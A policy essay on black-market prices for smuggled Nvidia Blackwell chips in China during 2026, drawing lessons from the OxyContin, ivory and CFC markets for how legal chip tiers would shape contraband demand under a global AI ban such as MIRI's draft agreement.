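The price of an eight-chip B300 server is the best record of the black market in 2026. The B300 is a Blackwell data-centre chip that does 8-bit arithmetic about as fast as the B200. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from June that the server's price had more than doubled in six months, from 4 million yuan. Caijing tracked asking prices in Shenzhen from April to October. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) says that The Washington Post found servers there in late November for $3 million to $3.4 million, up from $2 million two months earlier.

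The last column of the table divides each B300 price by $550,000, which Caijing gives as the US factory price. This is also the midpoint of the $500,000 to $600,000 range that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave the Post.

| Date | Server (eight chips) | Price in China | Multiple of US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3 to 3.5 million yuan | about 1.5 |
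| December 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| April 2026 | B300 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| June 2026 | B300 | over 8 million yuan | about 2.2 |
| September 2026 | B300 | over 15 million yuan | about 4.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 | over 17 million yuan | about 4.6 |
| 9 November 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
| 25 November 2026 | B300 | $3 to 3.4 million | 5.5 to 6.2 |

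The multiple for December 2025 is probably too low. It would leave the smuggler almost no profit after costs, so the US price was probably below $550,000 at the time. Chinese prices can also include 13% value-added tax, which a legal importer would also pay. Both adjustments are small compared with the rise in the price of a smuggled Blackwell server, from about $23,000 per H100e in July 2025 to around $160,000 by late November 2026.

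Those late prices are vendors' quotes for servers that nobody authenticated. Caijing reported that one broker went to a Shenzhen hotel where the owner of some B300s was supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 other people looking for the same owner. All of them were middlemen, and none had a server to sell. After two months the broker had not completed a deal. When many brokers advertise the same few machines, or machines that do not exist, quotes can rise well above what anyone pays.

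A contract that Caijing saw is stronger evidence. On 8 September a company agreed to pay 10.3 million yuan, including tax, for each B300 server, to be delivered within four to eight weeks. That is about 2.8 times the US price. Sellers were then asking over 15 million yuan for servers available immediately.

The gap exists partly because sellers break their promises. Suppose a seller agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan and the price rises to 13 million before it arrives. The seller can pay the buyer a 30% penalty of 2.1 million yuan, sell the server to someone else, and still be 3.9 million yuan better off. Buyers know this, so they pay extra for a server they can take away the same day. If the quotes are real, the multiple of five or six therefore applies to servers that are available immediately, and companies that order in advance may pay much less.

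Cheaper products also rose in price. TechSpot reports that the RTX 5090 went from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan in five months. It had cost less than 25,000 yuan in September 2025, so its price had changed little for most of a year before that rise. Buyers also returned to chips they had rejected. In 2025 Chinese companies considered the RTX Pro 6000D too expensive for its performance. Nvidia has since discontinued it, and its price in China has doubled, according to 권.

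### Fewer legal chips or harder smuggling?

Chinese buyers lost legal sources of chips in these months, and smugglers lost routes. Either change, or the growth of AI in China, could have raised the price of a smuggled server.

The timing suggests that the loss of legal chips was not the main reason buyers came to pay several times the US price for smuggled ones. Legal sales of the H20 collapsed in April 2025 and never recovered, yet at the end of that year a smuggled B300 server still cost little more than it did in the United States. Smugglers were bringing in enough chips in 2025 to meet whatever demand the ban had shifted to them. Stocks of H20s from early 2025 may have delayed the effect, though a delay of most of a year seems unlikely.

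Smuggling routes became noticeably worse while prices rose. People in the trade told the Financial Times that they began to send shipments through Europe in late 2025 because of American pressure on South-East Asia, and did so more often in the following months. According to TechSpot's summary, smugglers could send complete training servers through South-East Asia, but through Europe they mostly send single chips, which the buyer has to build into a working system. The new routes also carry less and are less reliable. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over servers that had gone to China, and Washington tightened its restrictions again after revelations involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company it suspects of diverting chips.

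Enforcement was not always strict. According to Shalev, the Commerce Department moved some of its export-control agents to the security detail of its secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Post's reporters had little trouble finding Blackwell servers on offer, but chips still seem to have been scarce. The price of complete servers rose about as much as one would expect if smuggling routes had tightened.

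Tighter smuggling routes do not easily explain why the price of the RTX Pro 6000D doubled, because US law never banned the chip and American enforcement did not directly affect its supply. Nvidia had stopped making it and Beijing had told companies not to buy it, but buyers wanted it much more than in 2025. Either companies that could no longer get smuggled chips settled for this weaker legal one, or Chinese companies needed more computing power of every kind. The same two explanations could also explain the orders for the RTX PRO 5500.

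The November rule on remote access is a cleaner test, because it removed a legal outlet on a known date. So far there is no sign of an extra jump in prices in the week after it took effect. Between late September and 9 November, the price of a B300 server rose from $2 million to $2.8 million, or about 5% a week. At that pace it would have reached about $3.2 million by 25 November without any new rule, and the Post found prices of $3 million to $3.4 million. Some companies may have bought before the rule took effect, because they expected it or had already lost rented chips to Nvidia's quota.

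Tighter smuggling routes and growing demand therefore seem to have started the price rise, while the lack of legal chips allowed it to go so far. Nvidia's Chinese list price for an H200 server works out at about $220,000. Two and a half of those servers have the arithmetic speed of one B300 server and would have cost $550,000. If Chinese companies could have bought H200s freely at that price, few would have paid $3 million, six times the US price, for a B300 server, however badly the smuggling routes were working.

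### The argument over selling the H200

This comparison also best supports the claim that H200 sales would undercut smugglers. TechSpot comes close to making that claim when it says that licensed supplies that "never materialized" had partly fuelled smuggling. Those who campaigned for the sales also had other reasons. Huang wanted access to a market worth $50 billion, and Nvidia blamed "outdated" export controls for the scramble over the RTX PRO 5500, Stan reports. Trump's approval brought the US government a quarter of the proceeds. Supporters can also use Xiang's point about software, since developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have more reason to abandon CUDA for a Chinese platform.

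Critics of China in Washington objected that its military would use the chips, Reuters reported. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records to make a similar case. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales in China. If that is true, licensed sales could strengthen smuggling networks by giving them legitimate business and a closer relationship with Nvidia. But the request alone does not show that any sales went through these companies, and BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies applied to export.

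Another objection, which is partly right, is that China wants more computing power than any permitted number of H200s would provide, so smugglers would go on selling Blackwell chips to customers who wanted more. A cap on sales leaves some customers without chips, and those customers set the black-market price. But companies that got H200s would have less reason to pay a large premium for smuggled chips, so smugglers would probably sell fewer chips at lower prices. Military buyers, who could not get the H200 legally, could then buy smuggled chips for less.

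Sales that undercut smugglers would not necessarily limit China's computing power. Suppose Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 879,868 licensed chips and each was about as fast as an H100. At the replacement ratios of 0.1 to 0.3 that seemed most likely for the H20 ban, smuggling would have fallen by 90,000 to 260,000 H100e. The fall might be larger, because the H200 is a much better substitute for a smuggled chip than the H20 was. But even if the legal chips had eliminated smuggling equal to the 2025 total of about 480,000 H100e, China would still have gained about 400,000 H100e overall. The case for selling the H200 is therefore good if the main goal is to put smugglers out of business, but not if it is to limit China's computing power.

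## What other bans show when legal substitutes are added or removed

No government has banned AI chips worldwide, so evidence on such a ban has to come from other markets. In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin made it harder to abuse, and some users moved to heroin while others found similar legal pills. In 2008 four African countries sold legal ivory to China and Japan, and elephant poaching rose, although researchers dispute whether the sale was the cause. In the 1990s rich countries phased out CFC refrigerants, which destroy the ozone layer. Smugglers still sold CFCs to many American customers, even though legal replacements existed.

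The table compares these markets with the one for chips.

| | Opioids | Ivory | CFCs | AI chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are buyers addicted? | Many are | No | No | No |
| Are they tied to equipment they already own? | No | No | Yes, older cars | Partly, through software |
| Who makes the illegal product? | Heroin producers | Poachers | Legal factories abroad | Nvidia, for legal buyers abroad |
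| Can an inspector tell legal from illegal? | Yes | Hardly | Hardly | Yes for the H20, not easily for the H200 |

### OxyContin: taking a legal drug away

OxyContin releases the opioid oxycodone slowly, over 12 hours. People who crushed the original pill got the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue Pharma, its only maker, stopped shipping that version and sold one that was hard to crush. The new pill still worked for patients who took it as prescribed, but it was much less useful to people who wanted a high. When the H20 replaced the H800, the new product likewise still suited one group of customers but not another.

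Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states by their rates of OxyContin misuse before the pill was reformulated in 2010. These ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. After the reformulation, heroin deaths rose most in the states with the most misuse, as expected if the new pill pushed people towards heroin. Before 2010, misuse rates and heroin death rates were almost unrelated.

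For each percentage point that OxyContin misuse fell, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. That is about three deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. Heroin deaths per head rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013, and Alpert and colleagues estimate that they would have risen by only 21% without the new pill. This is an upper estimate of the pill's effect, because it relies on a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin. But the basic result held up in several checks. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, and cocaine deaths did not follow the same pattern.

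Total overdose deaths did not fall. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, also blamed the new pill, and in a summary for the Cato Institute they wrote that heroin deaths seemed to have replaced other opioid deaths one for one. But heroin is more lethal than OxyContin, so a minority of users could have caused all the extra deaths by switching. The replacement ratio could therefore have been below 1. A small survey cited by Alpert and colleagues suggests that only a minority switched. Of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes, 33% said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those (23% of the whole group) had switched to heroin. People in treatment may not be typical users.

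The main criticism of these studies is that they overlooked other legal pills. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) used records, recently released by a court, of every oxycodone pill sold in the United States. From 2006 to 2012, OxyContin made up only 3% of those pills, or about 20% after adjusting for strength. Most of the rest were generic pills that people could still crush. In cities where OxyContin misuse had been high, extra sales of generic oxycodone replaced 55% to 68% of the lost OxyContin sales. Zhang and Guth reproduced the earlier finding that heroin deaths rose more in places with more OxyContin misuse, but only when they left generic oxycodone out of the analysis.

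The paper's own result is not conclusive. OxyContin and generic oxycodone were popular in the same places, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the main analysis found no statistically significant link between generic oxycodone and heroin deaths. The study also had no direct survey data on misuse of generic oxycodone, so it relied instead on answers about Percocet, a brand name people often used for generic pills.

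In *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) found that after OxyContin's maker made it harder to crush, some users switched to Opana ER, a rival slow-release opioid that they could still crush. They found no shift to generic oxycodone. Use of Opana ER roughly doubled in 18 months, which offset about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use. In February 2012 Opana ER's maker made it harder to crush too. Its use fell back to its old level, and heroin deaths began to rise faster in the states where it had been popular. Graham and colleagues estimate that without the shift to Opana ER, heroin deaths per head would have grown by 231% between 2009 and 2016 instead of 343%.

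While it was on sale, a legal substitute seems to have kept some people away from heroin. It may also have left more people addicted by the time sales ended, which would help explain why the later wave of heroin deaths was so large. The closest parallel for chips is the worry that legal sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software.

The move to heroin probably overstates how readily chip buyers would turn to smugglers. Someone in withdrawal needs a drug within hours, but a data-centre operator can wait, as some apparently did in July 2025 when the US government promised to allow the H20 again. Heroin producers can also make more heroin when demand rises, while chip smugglers can only divert chips that Nvidia made for other buyers.

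### Ivory: adding a legal supply

Governments banned international trade in ivory by treaty in 1989. In July 2008 they approved a single sale from the stockpiles of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe, which had collected the tusks legally. China bought 62 tonnes and Japan 45. Supporters hoped legal ivory would lower the price and make poaching less profitable.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, set out what this theory predicts. Suppose that when the black-market price rises by a dollar, smugglers supply *s* more units and buyers want *d* fewer. Legal sales then reduce illegal sales by:

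legal sales × *s* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

If *s* is 1 and *d* is 3, every 100 legal units displace 25 illegal ones. If smugglers supply the same quantity at any price, *s* is zero, and legal sales lower the black-market price without reducing the quantity smuggled.

The same formula gives the replacement ratio when a government bans the legal product, if all of that product's customers would consider the illegal one. Even then, the ratio can be well below 1, because the displaced customers push up the price of the illegal product and some buyers drop out.

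The formula leaves out two ways that legal sales can increase illegal ones. Legal sales may make the product more respectable, which brings in new buyers, and they may make smuggling cheaper, because illegal goods can pass as legal ones. Either effect could outweigh the displacement.

Hsiang and Sekar tested this with records of elephant deaths. Since 2002, field staff at 79 sites in Africa and Asia had been recording what share of the dead elephants they found had been killed by poachers. The results suggested that poaching jumped by about 66% when governments announced the sale, and that ivory smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%. Natural elephant deaths and Chinese purchases of other precious materials showed no similar jump.

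Advisers to CITES, the treaty organisation that had approved the sale, rejected this finding and said that illegal trade had already begun to rise in about 2007. The dispute then turned to how much weight to give each site, as a World Bank blog post explains. At 24 of the 77 sites in the data, staff found fewer than three carcasses on average, while seven large sites accounted for 51.5% of all the poached elephants. If staff at a small site find two carcasses each year and the number killed by poachers rises from one to two, the poached share doubles. A simple average counts that as much as a doubling at a site with 200 carcasses. When a critic named Underwood gave more weight to sites with more carcasses, the jump in 2008 disappeared.

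In a reply that CITES circulated, Hsiang and Sekar called the pooled figure "a meaningless number" and said that their critics' method, done correctly, gave almost the same result as their own. They also said they had never claimed the sale was the only cause. According to Save the Elephants, CITES also pointed to rhinos. Poachers in South Africa killed 13 in 2007 and later nearly 1,200 a year, although there had been no legal sale of rhino horn. Growing demand in Asia could explain the increases in both rhino and elephant poaching, but not an abrupt jump in elephant poaching in 2008.

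With only one sale to study, researchers may never be able to tell statistically whether it made poaching worse. But both sides agree that the illegal trade grew in the years around it, so the sale did not flood the market as its supporters had hoped. One reason may be that little legal ivory reached buyers. The first shipments arrived in spring 2009, and the Chinese and Japanese governments then released the ivory gradually. Chinese companies were in a similar position in 2026, when Washington had licensed hundreds of thousands of chips but few had arrived.

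Legal ivory might have encouraged smuggling by reducing the stigma of buying ivory and by making smuggled ivory easier to pass off as legal. Both effects apply less to chips. Buying a smuggled chip is generally legal in China, so legal sales have little stigma to remove, and a smuggled B200 cannot pass for a legal H20. The H200 is more like ivory, since a licensed one and a smuggled one are the same product.

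### CFCs: a substitute that did not fit old cars

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out CFCs. The European Union banned most production in 1995 and the United States followed in 1996, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. New cars used a safer refrigerant. But in early 1997, 80 million older vehicles on American roads still had air conditioners that ran on CFCs, and converting one could cost up to $300, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*.

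CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in Mexico or India, where factories could still make them legally, and $13 to $20 a pound on the American black market, according to the Minnesota Daily. For the price of converting one car, a garage could buy 15 to 23 pounds of smuggled refrigerant, enough to refill several cars. Officials had seized 1.5 million pounds in total, but estimated that smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds in a single year. By 1995, CFCs were second only to cocaine as contraband at the port of Miami, according to EIA.

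Smuggled CFCs were hard to spot because garages could still legally buy CFCs from old stocks. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told buyers to be suspicious of any refrigerant that cost less than the $4.35-a-pound tax on it, according to the trade magazine ACHR News. That test would have missed any smuggler who charged the normal price.

The CFC case is the weakest evidence of the three on what a ban does. It rests on prosecutions and officials' estimates, with no comparison to a place that had no legal substitute. The tax complicates it further, because it made smuggling profitable even while CFCs were legal. The Justice Department's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1994) describes the first known case, involving 100 tons, and attributes the black market to both the tax and the shrinking legal supply. That indictment came before the American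 ban took effect, so the ban cannot have started the trade.

Still, the high cost of converting old cars to the new refrigerant helps explain why a legal substitute did not stop the smuggling. A Chinese company with software written for Nvidia's chips faces a similar conversion if it switches to Huawei's, because it has to rewrite its code. A near-threshold Nvidia chip doesn't require this, which makes it a better substitute for a smuggled one than its speed alone would suggest.

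Unlike demand for CFCs, though, demand for smuggled chips could keep growing long after a ban. Car owners needed CFCs to refill leaking air conditioners, so the number of customers could only fall as they scrapped their cars. Chips keep working for years without any new supply, and Chinese companies buy more mainly to expand.

### When a legal substitute reduces illegal trade

Legal substitutes worked best in the opioid market, where they immediately did what buyers wanted and were available in large quantities. Even there, the benefit of Opana ER ended when its maker changed the pill. The H20 met both conditions for inference but not for training.

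The legal substitute for CFCs did not stop the smuggling because switching to it cost more than buying smuggled CFCs. This can happen even when the substitute itself is cheap and plentiful, if customers have to replace or convert something else before they can use it.

A legal supply is most likely to increase smuggling when it is small, looks the same as the illegal product and makes buying more acceptable. Ivory arguably met all three conditions, so Hsiang and Sekar's explanation is plausible even though their statistics are disputed. Licensed H200s would meet the first two if only a few arrived.

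The effect of removing a substitute also depends on how quickly illegal suppliers can expand. Heroin deaths kept rising for at least three years after OxyContin's reformulation, and the chip smugglers who sold a few cards at a time in 2023 were filling orders for thousands a year later. The replacement ratio is therefore likely to be lowest just after a ban and to rise as smugglers find new sources, until they can divert no more chips from legal buyers elsewhere.

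## What a global ban would leave legal, and where demand would go

Governments could ban the building of more advanced AI worldwide and still let people buy some chips legally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one of the most detailed drafts of such a ban, would leave a good deal legal. It was published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

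Governments could choose between at least three designs:

- a total ban, under which nobody may own or use AI chips
- MIRI's draft, under which people may use AI chips in monitored data centres or in small clusters of their own
- an open-sale limit, under which every country bans chips above a certain performance and lets anyone buy weaker ones, much as the United States has done with China

To compare their effects on demand, we assume that all three would be equally effective at stopping production of the chips they forbid, and that outlawing AI training would deter buyers equally under each.

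MIRI says that if governments could not monitor chip factories and prevent smuggling, they could fall back on a near-total ban, which would prohibit production of all new AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposed agreements, also treats halting production as a worst-case measure.

### What MIRI's draft would allow

The draft is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, which it defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can measure what a model can do before training it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

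| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Running a model that already exists | Allowed |
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors approve |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
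| Owning a cluster of up to 16 H100e with up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory | Allowed without monitoring |
| Owning a larger cluster | Allowed only in a registered, monitored facility |

A training run of 10^24 operations would cost about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. DeepSeek's V3 took about three times as many operations, so the draft agreement would have banned it. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the same limits and says that a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about sixteen H100s.

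Owners of larger clusters would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Large data centres could stay where they are, monitored by inspectors and cameras. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors could also slow the links between chips in these facilities, so that the chips could run models but not train them. The US government tried something similar in 2022, but DeepSeek got around it with good programming. MIRI's version could work better because inspectors could slow the links much more than Nvidia did and would be on site to see what the chips were doing.

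### Where each group of buyers would go

Under a global ban, a chip can be illegal without ever crossing a border, so "contraband" describes these chips better than "smuggled".

| Buyers | Total ban | MIRI's draft | Open-sale limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Contraband, or go without | Monitored data centres or small clusters | Weaker legal chips |
| Large training runs | Contraband | Contraband | Weaker legal chips in large numbers, or contraband |
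| Small research users | Contraband, including gaming cards | Small clusters | Weaker legal chips |
| Buyers barred from legal supply | Contraband | Contraband, or monitored chips rented abroad | Contraband, including weaker chips |

In China, inference customers were the easiest to keep away from smugglers. During the H20 ban, smuggled chips replaced only about 7% of the inference capacity they lost. MIRI's draft would give them better chips than the H20, since monitored data centres could run existing models on the world's fastest chips. They could not legally get newer models that broke the training limit, so anyone who wanted one would have to use it in secret.

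The Chinese evidence is a poor guide to the effects of a total ban, because a Chinese company that lost the H20 could still buy from Huawei or rent Nvidia chips abroad, and a total ban would end both options. More inference customers would therefore look for smuggled chips. But fewer would be available, because smugglers could no longer divert new chips from legal customers abroad and would have to rely mostly on existing chips.

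The ivory formula shows that a ban shifts less trade to the black market when sellers cannot supply more as prices rise. So a total ban would probably produce more willing buyers than the H20 ban did, much higher prices, and a replacement ratio below the 0.1 to 0.6 that fits the H20 ban.

The existing stock is still large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. The rest include about 1.1 million in China and others held by an unknown mix of smaller owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. By comparison, smugglers took about 280,000 chips to China in 2025.

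In China, the weaker but legal H20 did little to stop customers from buying smuggled chips for large training runs, because a smuggled H100 was much better value for training. Under MIRI's draft, these customers would have even less reason to buy legal chips, because training a model near the frontier would be illegal on any chip.

The Chinese replacement ratios can also make smuggling look less serious than it would be under a global ban. Export controls are meant to keep China's computing power below America's, so they have still mostly worked if smuggling replaces a tenth of what they block. A global ban has to prevent every dangerous training run, so Scher and colleagues point out that the number of hidden chips matters, not their share of the total.

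Suppose a total ban removed 20 million chips from legal use and the black market replaced 1% of them. Those 200,000 chips would be enough for more than 80 clusters the size of the 2,400-H100 order that reporters found in China. Running at 40% of its peak speed, each cluster could do 10^24 operations in about 12 days.

The small research users who bought two or four A100s in Shenzhen in 2023 probably paid double because they could not get a legal chip quickly enough. MIRI's draft would let nearly all of them legally own the chips they need. A university could own one server of eight H200s, the usual purchase in the Chinese tenders that Reuters reviewed, and stay well under the limit of 16 H100 equivalents for chips outside monitored facilities. A standard server of eight B200s would have to be in a monitored facility because it has the computing power of 20 H100s.

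A university could be allowed to own a small cluster but be unable to buy one. The draft would let the United States and China cap the number of AI chips made each year, and if they set the cap too low, small users could face waiting lists again. An open-sale limit would have the same problem if makers had better uses for their factories, as Nvidia did with the RTX PRO 5500.

In China, the buyers barred from legal supply were mostly military institutes and blacklisted companies, and legal sales to other customers did almost nothing to reduce the barred buyers' demand. Under a global ban, the barred buyers would mostly be countries that refused to join, plus anyone whose plans inspectors would reject.

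MIRI's draft agreement would by default bar sales of AI chips to countries outside it. Selling those countries any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process, which is more than a decade old, or a more advanced one would require approval. Those countries could still rent AI chips in member countries, under monitoring, unless members decided to stop that too. MIRI argues separately that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could hold back countries that stay out.

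A blacklisted Chinese laboratory is a poor model for a government trying to evade a global ban. The laboratory bought from a local market that also served thousands of ordinary companies. A government could send its own agents to buy chips abroad, hide the chips on military bases and protect the people who brought them in. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states expecting a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand, as Chinese companies did before the American controls. Chips already smuggled into China are a similar head start, since they are missing from the sales records that inspectors would use to find them.

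### How old chips and gaming cards become contraband

A total ban would have to define an AI chip. If the definition covered only data-centre chips, gaming cards would stay legal and buyers would use them instead, as Chinese buyers already do with the RTX 5090.

MIRI's *Summary* says that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer computers. A few dozen gaming cards could therefore do the work of several H100s, although slower links would make them less efficient for training. To leave no legal substitute, a government would have to ban those cards too. Buyers would then turn to the next best legal chips, perhaps older cards or professional graphics chips, and the government would have to decide whether to ban those. The US lowered its limits on sales to China step by step in the same way.

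Each step extends the ban to people who have nothing to do with advanced AI, such as gamers, film studios and engineers who run simulations. Some of them would illegally keep their cards or buy more. They would give dealers a steady income and make it harder for police to notice the few buyers collecting cards for a training run.

Most people who have proposed controls on computing power want to avoid restricting consumer chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends leaving small-scale and consumer chips alone. In its draft, MIRI doubts that governments could monitor consumer computers and says it would be wrong to do so. The draft sets its limit by computing power rather than type of chip because MIRI sees no clear line between AI chips and others. One gaming card is therefore far below the limit, while a warehouse full of them is above it.

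### What an unmonitored cluster could do

The time that a small cluster needs for 10^24 operations shows how much MIRI's limit really permits. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. If 16 of them run at 40% of that speed, which is typical for training, they do:

16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second

At that rate, 10^24 operations take 158 million seconds, or about five years. MIRI estimates two years because it assumes the chips use faster 8-bit arithmetic and run at 50% of their peak speed. Either way, a laboratory could train a small model in a few weeks but would need years to reach the banned level.

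An H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing power, so about 107 H20s make up 16 H100e. Like the H100s, they would need about five years, or a little over three if they run at the 60% of peak speed that CNAS assumes for the H20 in training.

107 H20s have eight times as much memory as 16 H100s and can read it eight times as fast. They could serve far more users, and the extra memory would make them much more useful for training as part of a larger network. Until April 2026, MIRI's draft put no limit on memory, so almost anyone could have owned such a cluster without telling inspectors. MIRI then added a cap of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes, so the number anyone could own unmonitored fell from about 107 to 13.

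| | 16 H100s | 107 H20s | 13 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 16 H100e | 16 H100e | 1.9 H100e |
| Memory | 1,280 GB | 10,272 GB | 1,248 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 54 TB/s | 428 TB/s | 52 TB/s |
| Time for 10^24 operations at 40% of peak | 5 years | 5 years | 41 years |
| Allowed without monitoring since April 2026? | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column suggests that the H20 would be a better legal chip than the H100 for a government that wanted to allow inference but hinder training. Thirteen H20s read memory almost as fast as 16 H100s, so they are about as good at running a chatbot for a few users. They also have enough memory for the best openly available models, whose parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes, according to Barnett. But the 13 H20s are eight times slower at training than the 16 H100s.

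The US government reached nearly the opposite conclusion in April 2025, when it restricted the H20 because of its memory bandwidth and links to other chips. It had some reason to, since developers now use inference to build models as well as to run them. It was also worried about thousands of H20s in one supercomputer, rather than 13 in a university.

### Why better algorithms shrink the legal tier

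The five years in this example is the time needed to perform a fixed number of operations. Governments worry about the time needed to reach a certain level of ability, which falls as researchers find better ways to train. A better model design, better data or a better balance between model size and the amount of data lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the same chips finish sooner.

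Estimates of this progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of roughly two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about six, and Barnett cites estimates from three to 60.

Much of the disagreement may be about scale. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main inventions since 2012 on small models and could account for a gain of less than 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest came from improvements that help more as training runs get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

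The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to train a model that needs 10^24 operations, and so five years, with today's methods.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | If training starts after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 40 months | 27 months | 18 months |
| 3 times | 20 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 6 times | 10 months | 7 weeks | 8 days |

With algorithms improving threefold each year, a laboratory would finish soonest by waiting about 18 months before starting. That would take two and a half years, including the wait, compared with five years if it started at once.

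The slow rate in the top row probably does not apply to this cluster. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and 10^24 operations is much closer to the scale of modern commercial models, where the gains were large. The slow rate is more likely to apply to gaming cards. A card with a fifth of an H100's speed is 80 times slower than the 16-chip cluster. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would make up that difference in four years. At 1.5 times a year, they would need nearly 11.

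MIRI's draft would outlaw research on much more efficient training methods and limit medium-sized training runs to methods on an approved list. If the ban on research held, the five years would not get shorter. But MIRI says progress can come in jumps, and cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A few people working privately could make such a discovery, and inspectors might not learn of it until someone had used it.

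Governments could instead lower the limits as algorithms improve. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency with the power to do this, and MIRI's draft mentions cutting the limit from 16 H100e to 8. Each cut would require some legal owners to give up chips or move them into a monitored facility. Some would probably hide their chips instead, and some would buy replacements from smugglers, as buyers did when the United States restricted exports of the H800 and the H20.

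### A useful chip is also useful for cheating

A legal chip draws customers away from smugglers only if it has enough memory, fast links and familiar software, and those features also make it easy to combine thousands of such chips. Nvidia's H20 has all three. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H20s in one data centre could do 10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest training runs up to 2025, in about six and a half months. Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 alone.

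An open-sale limit is therefore seriously flawed, because a company could break a ban on large training runs using only legal chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) makes the same criticism of today's export controls, which rest on the assumption that someone can stop buyers from combining weaker chips but provide no way to do it. If smuggling declined after an open-sale limit took effect, one reason might be that people were doing the forbidden work on legal chips.

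Making the legal chip weaker would not solve this. If it were half as fast, a company would need twice as many, along with more electricity and space. That would make a secret training run more expensive but would not limit its size. The weaker chip would also be worse value for everyone else, so more buyers would consider a smuggled one.

MIRI's limit on cluster size addresses the actual problem, but it works only if inspectors can find the clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect facilities with around 10,000 H100s or more but might miss smaller ones. MIRI does not expect governments to finish registering clusters of about 16 H100s until the second year of the agreement, and it admits that clusters of that size probably cannot be monitored reliably.

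People could also combine small clusters over the internet. Ten laboratories with 16 H100s each could do 10^24 operations in six months if they lost no speed by working at a distance. The draft forbids this, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that inspectors who found one of the clusters would see a set of chips that anyone may own. MIRI added the memory cap for this reason. It estimates that the cap nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites. People would have to install and maintain tens of thousands of sites, and at least one of them would be likely to reveal the operation.

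The cap is less effective against a smaller project that wants to go only slightly over the limit, because ten sites are much easier to keep secret than 10,000. How generous the legal tier can be therefore depends on how large a training run must be to be dangerous, which nobody knows. MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a wide margin for error.

### The case for keeping a legal tier

The strongest argument for a legal tier is that it would give current chip owners a reason to keep their chips in legal use. Under MIRI's draft, an H100 in a registered data centre would still earn money from inference, so a smuggler would have to offer more than that income to get it. Under a total ban it would earn nothing, and its owner would have a strong incentive to sell it to a smuggler or hide it in the hope that the ban would end. Governments could buy the chips instead, but 20 million chips at $10,000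 each would cost $200 billion.

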